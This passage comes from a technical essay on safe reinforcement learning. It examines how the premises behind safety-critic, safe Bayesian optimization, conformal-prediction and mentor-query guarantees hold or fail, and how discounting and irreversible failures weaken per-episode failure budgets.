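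The mismatch between Bellman error and value error grew when the data came from noisier versions of the policy being evaluated. On the half-cheetah, a critic trained directly on the Bellman error had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.96 with the policy's own data and 0.09 with the noisiest data, while its value error rose from 3% to 50% of the average true value. With the noisiest data, a critic trained by the usual iterative method had a Bellman error of 144, about 1,600 times higher, but half the value error. These critics predicted reward, but the Bellman equation also holds for risk.

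SAILR's theorem already includes the factor 1/(1 − γ) that converts σ, a one-sided Bellman error, into a value error. ProSh's bound starts from the value error, so an engineer who knows only the Bellman error has to apply this factor twice. If the Bellman error is at most e everywhere, ProSh's extra term can reach 2e/(1 − γ_c)², or 80,000e at the γ_c of 0.995 in its experiments. Both bounds require the largest error over all states and actions, but the data contain only the errors on recorded steps.

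### What studies of safety critics have measured

The direct way to measure a critic's value error is to run the policy many times, average the costs, and compare the result with the critic's estimate. Gao and colleagues did this for two standard methods, CPO and a Lagrangian method, using 1,000 episodes to estimate each true value. Both critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost during training.

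They attribute this to how the algorithms choose low-cost actions. Suppose two routes both have a risk of 0.02, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. The estimates are right on average, but the lower of the two averages only 0.015, and an agent that tries to reduce cost follows the lower one. Their remedy stores unsafe states and adds a cost to states that resemble them. This brought the average error close to zero and reduced violations. Adding a fixed amount to every cost worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

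A critic can also rank states well without giving the right values. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) evaluated a critic on a simulated four-legged robot with six random seeds. The highest-scoring tenth of states had 6.88 times the overall collision rate, so about 69% of collisions followed from those states and 31% from states with lower scores. This ranking is useful for choosing what to practice, as the method does, but a filter with a threshold also needs accurate values. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas an algorithm compares a cost critic's value with a budget, so an underestimate can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

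*TAIL-Safe* (2026), a safety monitor for robot arms, has some of the best published figures. On held-out data, its critic classified 0.84% of cases wrongly as safe and 1.58% wrongly as unsafe. The paper calls its calibration error of 0.37 reasonable, but on the usual scale from 0 to 1 that would be large, with the stated probabilities off by 37 percentage points on average. The held-out figures also don't capture errors in the digital twin, the simulated copy of the real setup from which the critic learned. The twin had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

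Some methods train several critics and use the most pessimistic prediction. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and builds the training target from the higher of two predictions, whereas ProSh uses the lower one. The paper calls this a heuristic for reducing the error, since disagreement among critics does not limit how wrong they can be. For example, four critics trained on fifty crossings without a fall can all give the ledge a value of 0.

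One theorem can also have some premises that samples can test and others that they can't. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents learn from steps simulated by a learned model, and the theorem depends on the model's average cost error on states the agents actually visit. The paper compares predicted and actual costs over the first million steps and estimates the resulting term at about 0.05 per 14 simulated steps. The theorem also has a term for errors in the predicted transitions, which "cannot be bounded from the logs at all".

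### Constants that the data can't supply

Safe Bayesian optimization tunes a machine by trying one setting after another, while avoiding any whose performance would fall below a threshold. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm, uses a Gaussian process with an error margin of β times the standard deviation, much as SOOPER's theory does. In the theory, β is the sum of the kernel norm and a term for the measurement noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that all implementations they know of instead use rules of thumb such as β = 2, which invalidates the safety guarantee.

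SafeOpt was run 10,000 times on one test function. With a permitted failure probability of 0.01, at most about 100 runs should have tried an unsafe setting.

| Error margin | Runs with an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Formula with the true kernel norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| β = 2 | 2,862 |

The formula works if the norm is right, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive an upper bound on it from realistic knowledge in nontrivial cases. The computable descriptions of the norm give only lower bounds. A deliberately high guess can stop exploration altogether, and without knowing the norm's rough scale, nobody can tell whether a guess is high. A follow-up paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that such algorithms can't currently guarantee safety in practice.

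The norm can instead be estimated from data, but this requires its own assumption. *PACSBO* (2024) still assumes that the unknown function belongs to the class of functions the kernel can describe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. It cites an earlier finding that the norm of the fitted function is lower than that of the true one, which makes the fitted function's norm an unsafe estimate.

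Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm with a Lipschitz constant L and a limit on measurement noise, and certify new settings from nearby tested ones, much as Murali and colleagues certify new states. If both limits are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting. Engineers can interpret L as the fastest rate at which the result can change, which is an advantage over the norm. But data alone only show that L is at least as large as the steepest slope seen so far. Two equal measurements 0.1 apart fit a flat function, but they also fit one with a dip between them, up to 0.05 deep if L is 1 and up to 5 deep if L is 100. Fiedler and colleagues add that the measurements needed to estimate L must already be safe.

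### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a stated error rate and makes no assumption about how accurate the predictor is. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it for a robot that can spill things:

1. Collect n action sequences that caused a spill.
2. Give each a score that is higher the less likely the learned model considered a spill.
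3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that it accepts only sequences with a higher score than that.

If a new sequence causes a spill, the filter then accepts it with probability at most α, because its score is equally likely to land at any rank among the old ones. This requires exchangeability, which holds if the new case comes from the same process as the recorded ones.

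The procedure needs recorded failures, because the position in step 3 can't exceed n. An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 spills, and 0.1% requires at least 999. Collecting this many failures is acceptable when they are water spills but not when they are aircraft crashes.

Exchangeability also conflicts with learning. Suppose the critic misclassifies 1% of dangerous ledges as solid ground. If the agent proposes shortcuts at random, the filter misses 1% of the dangerous ones. But because the filter blocks the other 99%, the agent receives the reward for crossing only at ledges the critic misses. Training therefore makes the agent propose those ledges more often, and the filter's miss rate rises from 1% toward 100%.

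*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) handles changing data by adjusting the threshold during operation. After each step, the method compares the learned safety value with an updated value based on the next observation. Its guarantee limits the average rate of actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe, so dangerous actions that the function classifies as safe aren't counted.

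Other methods correct the set of states that a learned function classifies as safe. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) corrects this set so that, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of its states is unsafe. A learner that visits those unsafe states more often than the test did can still fail at a rate above ε. Such corrections can also be stricter than necessary. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) counted rare inference failures separately from the filter's own errors, and could certify a filter that blocks considerably less.

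### Recalibration and formal verification

Wendl and colleagues write that recalibrating a model after training can make its uncertainty ranges calibrated in practice. For example, if ranges that should contain 95% of held-out outcomes contain only 80%, the engineer widens them until they contain 95%. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tests predictors that use camera images to estimate a robot's chance of staying safe. These were typically overconfident in the outcome they rated more likely, and recalibration consistently reduced the overconfidence. The paper's upper limits on the remaining calibration error held in more than 95% of cases.

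SOOPER's theorem assumes that the model's range contains the true dynamics in every state, so being right on average is not enough. If 1 in 1,000 recorded transitions happens at the ledge, a model can be wrong there every time and still be right about 99.9% of held-out transitions. Recalibration also assumes that future data resemble the held-out data.

Formal verification covers every input in a region without sampling. Suppose the critic near a ledge calculates Q_C = max(0, 0.5x − 0.1), where x is the robot's speed. For all speeds from 0.4 to 0.6, the value lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so a filter that blocks actions with values above 0.01 blocks the action throughout that range, including at untested speeds. Exact verification is practical mainly for small networks. The function in this example is a ReLU, a common type of unit that is either active or inactive, so a layer of 400 units, the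 width of ProSh's largest, has up to 2^400 combinations.

Such a proof covers only the network's output. Whether that output estimates risk correctly depends on what happens after the action. SAILR's inequality, for instance, contains an average over next states. The engineer therefore needs a model of the dynamics with a known error, which brings back the premise of a calibrated model. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) learns a neural model of the dynamics, uses conformal prediction to put a range around each prediction, and calculates which states the system could reach within a fixed number of steps. The result holds for that number of steps with a chosen confidence, and it again depends on exchangeability.

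### Monitors that detect a broken premise

Testing before training can miss a premise that fails later, such as when the weather changes. Monitoring during operation can show that a premise is false, though it can't confirm that the premise holds everywhere. If the floor sags where the model predicted firm ground, and the gap is larger than measurement noise can explain, the model isn't calibrated. A monitor can also count failures. If the failure probability is 0.01, as guaranteed, the chance of five or more failures in 100 episodes is only about 0.3%, so that many failures would be strong evidence against the guarantee. But this evidence comes only after the machine has failed five times, while checking the model's predictions can give a warning before any harm.

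Most published monitors look for unfamiliar situations or signs of an impending failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *SAFE* (2025) both set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, calibrated on successful runs. This limits the false alarm rate, the chance of an alarm during a run that would have succeeded. It doesn't limit the chance of missing a failure, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the guarantee. Limiting missed failures requires recorded failures, as in the spill example.

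The stated error rates also depend on whether the threshold is corrected for a small number of calibration runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction and therefore treats its error rate as approximate. With 20 runs and a target of 10%, an uncorrected threshold would have a false alarm rate of about 14%.

An alarm helps only if the machine can then do something safe. If stopping is dangerous, the machine needs a backup policy that works in the unfamiliar state that triggered the alarm. Trials from the usual starting states don't show whether the policy works there.

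## What the guarantees say about rare and irreversible failures

Even when every premise holds, a small failure budget per episode can add up to many failures over a whole training run. In their main comparison, Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the budget for Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) to 0.03. If every policy uses the full budget, 2,000 episodes produce 0.03 × 2,000 = 60 failures on average, and the chance of completing the first 100 episodes without a failure is 0.97^100, or about 5%.

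An engineer who wants at most a 5% chance of any failure in 2,000 episodes needs a failure probability of at most about 0.000026 per episode. By the 3/n rule, confirming that a single policy meets this limit takes about 117,000 trials without a failure, nearly 60 times as many episodes as the run.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit the total number of failures by shrinking the failure budget during training. With a budget of 0.03/√k in episode k, the expected total is about 2.6 failures after 2,000 episodes, but it reaches 60 after a million. They write that such training converges to a safe policy "that incurs no failures", but their square-root bound shows only that failures become rarer. The budget has to fall faster for the total to stay finite. With 0.03/k², the expected total stays below 0.05 however long training lasts. But the budget for episode 101 is then about 0.000003, and 100 episodes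 without a failure rule out only risks above about 0.03.

### One disaster and many small costs

A policy that often causes minor damage and one that rarely causes a disaster can both satisfy the same limit on average cost. The ProSh experiments used a cost of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.995, so the discounted cost of an episode can reach 200. Suppose one robot brushes against obstacles in every episode, at a cost of 10 each time. Another incurs no cost in 95% of episodes but spends the other 5% entirely inside a hazard, at a cost of 200 each time. Both robots average 10, so both satisfy a limit of 10.

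A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes the two robots. CVaR at the 5% level is the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes, which is 10 for the first robot and 200 for the second. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mention one such algorithm, SAMBA (2020), which learns a model of the dynamics and keeps the CVaR of the total cost below a threshold.

A CVaR constraint adds little when the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a policy fails with probability p, and p is below 0.05, its CVaR at the 5% level is p/0.05, so a CVaR limit of 0.2 is equivalent to limiting the failure probability to 0.01. The constraint does more than limit the failure probability only if the designer assigns higher costs to worse outcomes.

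Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 5% level is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, so limiting it can still allow rare disasters. A disaster with a cost of 1,000 that happens once in 10,000 episodes adds 0.1 to the mean cost and 2 to the CVaR, so a policy that risks it can satisfy a limit of 10 on either. The disaster is also hard to detect, with only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 test episodes.

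An almost-sure constraint is stricter because it requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. On the ledge path, any limit below 1 rules out the shortcut, no matter how large the reward or how rare the fall. But in many environments, no policy satisfies the constraint. For example, if a strong enough gust can push the agent off the detour too, every policy violates it. The every-step guarantee of MASE (the method with the emergency stop) is slightly weaker, since it allows violations with probability at most δ over all of training.

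### Late failures under discounting

Most of the theorems also discount late failures. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 459 adds 0.0099 to the discounted cost, so a policy that fails at that step in every episode stays within a discounted budget of 0.01. The table gives the earliest step at which a policy can fail in every episode and still meet the budget.

| γ | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
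| 0.7 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.995 | 919 | 1,379 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Wagener and colleagues bound the discounted failure probability, which is an average over time horizons. At γ = 0.99, all horizons of 459 steps or more together carry less than 1% of the weight in that average. The discounted failure probability is also the ordinary failure probability of an agent that is switched off with probability 0.01 after each step. Few machines work like that. For example, a robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 360,000 steps in a ten-hour shift.

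The six theorems treat discounting differently:

| Method | What the theorem limits | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| CSC | Failure probability of each policy | Defined without discounting, but the proof uses a discounted inequality |
| SAILR | Failure probability of each policy | Yes |
| SMBPO | The risk of one decision | Only in the penalty, which must grow with the time to failure |
| ProSh | Expected cost of each policy | Yes |
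| SOOPER | Expected cost in each episode | Yes |
| MASE | Cost of each step | None for a fixed limit per step, but yes for a cap on the total |

In some methods, discounting also loosens the filter as an episode goes on. SOOPER multiplies an action's predicted cost by γ^t before comparing it with the limit. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 0.01, a failure costs 1 and the model is exact, then after 459 steps without costs the rule allows an action that is certain to fail. When MASE caps the discounted total at 0.01, its limit on a single step grows by a factor of 1/γ after every step without a cost, and by step 459 it exceeds 1, the highest possible cost. ProSh's remaining budget can grow in the same way.

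SAILR's filter doesn't loosen over time, because it compares an action's risk with the backup policy's risk from the current state. With an exact critic and a threshold of 0, it is as strict at step 459 as at the start. A positive threshold can still allow distant failures. At 0.01, the filter passes an action that leads to certain failure 459 steps later, even if the backup policy would have avoided that failure.

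If an agent fails with probability 0.0001 at every step, its discounted failure probability at γ = 0.99 is 0.0098, just within a budget of 0.01. Its actual, undiscounted failure probability in a 500-step episode is about 0.049, so over 2,000 episodes it fails about 98 times on average. An every-step guarantee that allows a 5% chance of any failure in those million steps would require a risk per step of about 0.00000005, which is 2,000 times lower than the agent's.

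A discounted budget can guarantee an undiscounted one if it is small enough. A failure within the first H steps adds at least γ^H to the discounted cost, so

failure probability within H steps ≤ discounted failure probability / γ^H

For 500 steps and a true limit of 0.01, the discounted budget has to be 0.000066 at γ = 0.99, or 0.0061 at γ = 0.999. The higher discount factor allows a larger budget, but it also raises 1/(1 − γ), which multiplies the critic's error in SAILR's bound, from 100 to 1,000. Even with a perfectly safe backup policy and a threshold of 0, the error σ can be at most about 0.0000007 at γ = 0.99 and 0.000006 at γ = 0.999.

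An undiscounted limit on failure needs a fixed end point, because an agent with a constant risk per step, however small, eventually fails if it runs forever.

### Keeping the ability to return

All of these counts assume that the agent can try again after a failure. If nobody can repair the agent, then with a budget of 0.03 per episode it lasts about 33 episodes on average, and its chance of completing 2,000 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that safe reinforcement learning often deals with "fatal states", which the agent can't leave, and that the reward process is then non-ergodic. This means that the average over many agents doesn't describe what happens to one agent over time. If 100 agents each run one episode, about three fail, but a single agent that tries to run 100 episodes is lost before the end with probability 0.95.

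*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as keeping the ability to return. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually make up for every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't fly back after a crash. A novice pilot reduces the risk by staying low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off.

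In their setting, the agent is uncertain about its environment and has a belief, a probability distribution over possible environments. It starts in a home state and follows an outbound policy until it is recalled at a random time, when a return policy tries to bring it home. The outbound policy is safe at level δ if some return policy succeeds with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief, the recall time and the random outcomes of the agent's actions. A higher δ is therefore stricter, unlike in the other theorems, where a lower δ is. On the ledge path, if the recall always comes after the crossing, the shortcut is safe at level 0.98 but not at 0.99.

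Moldovan and Abbeel show why simpler definitions fail:

- It isn't enough to label individual states or actions as safe, because the danger can depend on how often the agent uses them. A filter that checks one action at a time has this problem on the path with ten ledges.
- It isn't enough that a way back exists in every possible environment. If the way back is on the left in one and on the right in the other, the agent has to know which one it is in.
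- It isn't enough to plan with an average of the possible environments. Suppose the door home is either always locked or always open, with equal probability. In the average environment, each attempt to open it succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying always gets home. In reality, it has a 0.5 chance of being locked out permanently.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The proof builds an environment from 3SAT, the problem of determining whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In this environment, each path is open only if a certain variable is true, and the agent believes all assignments are equally likely. The agent has a chance of returning home exactly when at least one assignment satisfies the formula, so deciding whether it has that chance would also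 solve the 3SAT problem.

Their algorithm avoids this difficulty by calculating a lower bound on the probability of return. It plans with the average environment but subtracts a correction for each step whose outcome is uncertain. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy whose corrected probability of return is at least δ. The method can be too cautious. In one example, the way back is blocked with probability 0.2, but the method estimates 0.4.

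Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover that can drive down steep slopes but can't climb back up. It explored a map of 2 by 1 kilometers for 15,000 steps. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, on a scale where higher is better:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
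| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover explored least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average environment, at a safety level of 0.98, did as badly. Certain return was impossible on this map, and Moldovan and Abbeel consider requiring it too strict for most environments, because an unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system.

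The safety level applies to each plan separately, and the theorem does not limit the total risk across plans. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so the risks can add up. If 35 successive steps each used the full 2% allowance, the rover would have about a 0.49 chance of still being able to return to its original starting point.

The guarantee also depends on the agent's belief. The rover began with satellite data on the terrain and could measure heights from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel write that learning about an action before trying it is critical for safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) builds on the same idea and has a return condition like the one in Murali and colleagues' algorithm.

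### What a learner can't avoid without help

Knowing the layout of an environment doesn't always tell an agent which irreversible choice is better. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors it can't tell apart. One leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. If the agent picks the left door with probability p, its chance of getting the low reward is 1 − p when the left door is the good one and p when it is the bad one. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more. More training doesn't help, because the agent can choose only once.

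*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what such an agent can achieve if it can consult a mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

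Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach 0 as T grows. They assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. The loss in safety is at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L.

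Their negative result is that this assumption isn't enough. For any algorithm that asks the mentor about a share of inputs approaching 0, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor is certain to avoid one. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and every input in advance.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f sections and gives the agent two possible actions. In each section, one action is safe, and the risk of the other rises from 0 at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are equally safe at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the next. An agent that asks fewer questions than there are sections has to guess in most of them, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

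Suppose L = 1 and there are 100 million rounds, a million sections and 10,000 questions. The questions cover at most 1% of the sections, so the agent takes the wrong action in about 50 million rounds, with an average risk of 1 in 4 million each time. These risks add up to about 12.4, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−12.4), or 4 in a million. The example is artificial, but it shows why limiting the size of each mistake isn't enough when mistakes can't be undone.

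### What occasional questions buy

Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for a mentor whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as the rules that choose one action below some cutoff and another above it. In that example, the inputs must also be random enough that nobody can place them exactly around the cutoff. The agent learns to imitate the mentor, so it makes few mistakes. It also asks for help whenever an input is far from the earlier ones, so each remaining mistake does little harm. The number of mistakes times the harm from each approaches 0.

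This result doesn't cover agents whose actions change the situations they face later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend it to such agents. Their environment has unlimited states, some of them impossible to leave, and the agent never gets a reset. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, with both starting from the same state. Each step works as follows:

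1. A learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar state in which the mentor, asked because the state was unfamiliar, chose that action.
3. If the closest such state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. At random times it also asks a question to keep the learning algorithm up to date.

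The proof first converts any algorithm that receives the correct answer in every round into one that receives it only occasionally. It then adds the check for unfamiliar states, which makes the total risk of catastrophe approach 0. Finally, it shows that any algorithm with this property also earns a high reward in an environment with irreversible actions. Roughly, if rewards are between 0 and 1, then over T steps, ending up in a worse state than the mentor loses at most T in reward. The chance that this ever happens approaches 0, so the average loss per step does too.

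The last stage depends on the total risk approaching 0, but CSC's square-root bound limits only the average failure rate. Over a million steps, the bound would allow on the order of 1,000 failures even ignoring its factor for the number of states and actions, and a single irreversible failure is enough to lose all later reward.

The guarantee weakens as the number n of variables that describe a state grows. The bounds on the total risk and on the share of steps with a question both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. The table gives this factor.

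| Variables n | T = 1 million | T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

With ten variables, halving the factor takes about four million times as many steps. The four-legged robot in the CSC experiments has 18 degrees of freedom, so in any realistic run the theorem would still allow the agent to ask its mentor for help most of the time. The agent could do better than the bound if its states vary in only a few important ways.

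On the ledge path, the agent can ask the mentor one question instead of making many crossings. It asks when it first reaches the fork, the mentor points to the detour, and the agent never has to risk a fall. The agent learns that the mentor avoids the shortcut, but not that the shortcut's risk is 0.02. If the mentor takes the shortcut, so does the agent, because the theorems compare it with the mentor rather than with the safest policy. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

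The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts, and the agent has to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat them as similar. Without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a simple class of policies and random inputs. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it needs a measure of distance for which local generalization holds.

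### When a small failure rate is enough

Defenders of failure budgets can reply that safety in engineering usually means a small, bounded failure rate. No brake or bridge has a failure probability of exactly zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add that people and animals also fail regularly while they learn. This is a good argument when failures are survivable, happen repeatedly and get reported.

If a warehouse robot drops a box in 3% of episodes and each dropped box costs $20, the company can expect 60 drops in 2,000 episodes, costing $1,200, and decide whether the training is worth it. A budget of 60 expected failures makes no sense for a Mars rover, because the first failure ends the mission. Its designers need a limit on the chance of any failure during the whole mission.

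An average describes many trials better than one. A company with 1,000 delivery robots, each with a 0.0001 chance of being destroyed per trip, loses about one robot for every ten trips the whole fleet makes. Each loss is permanent, but the company can keep operating. The average is a good guide to the company's losses only if the failures are largely independent. If the robots run the same policy and one rare type of storm destroys all of them, the average can still be one robot per ten fleet trips, but the company loses nothing for years and then loses the entire fleet in a day.

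A budget limits only recorded failures. A dropped box is easy to detect, but if a warehouse robot slightly weakens a shelf with each bump and the shelf collapses a month later, the cost signal for those episodes is 0. The robot can therefore meet a budget of 0.03, or even 0.0001, while making the collapse more likely with every episode.
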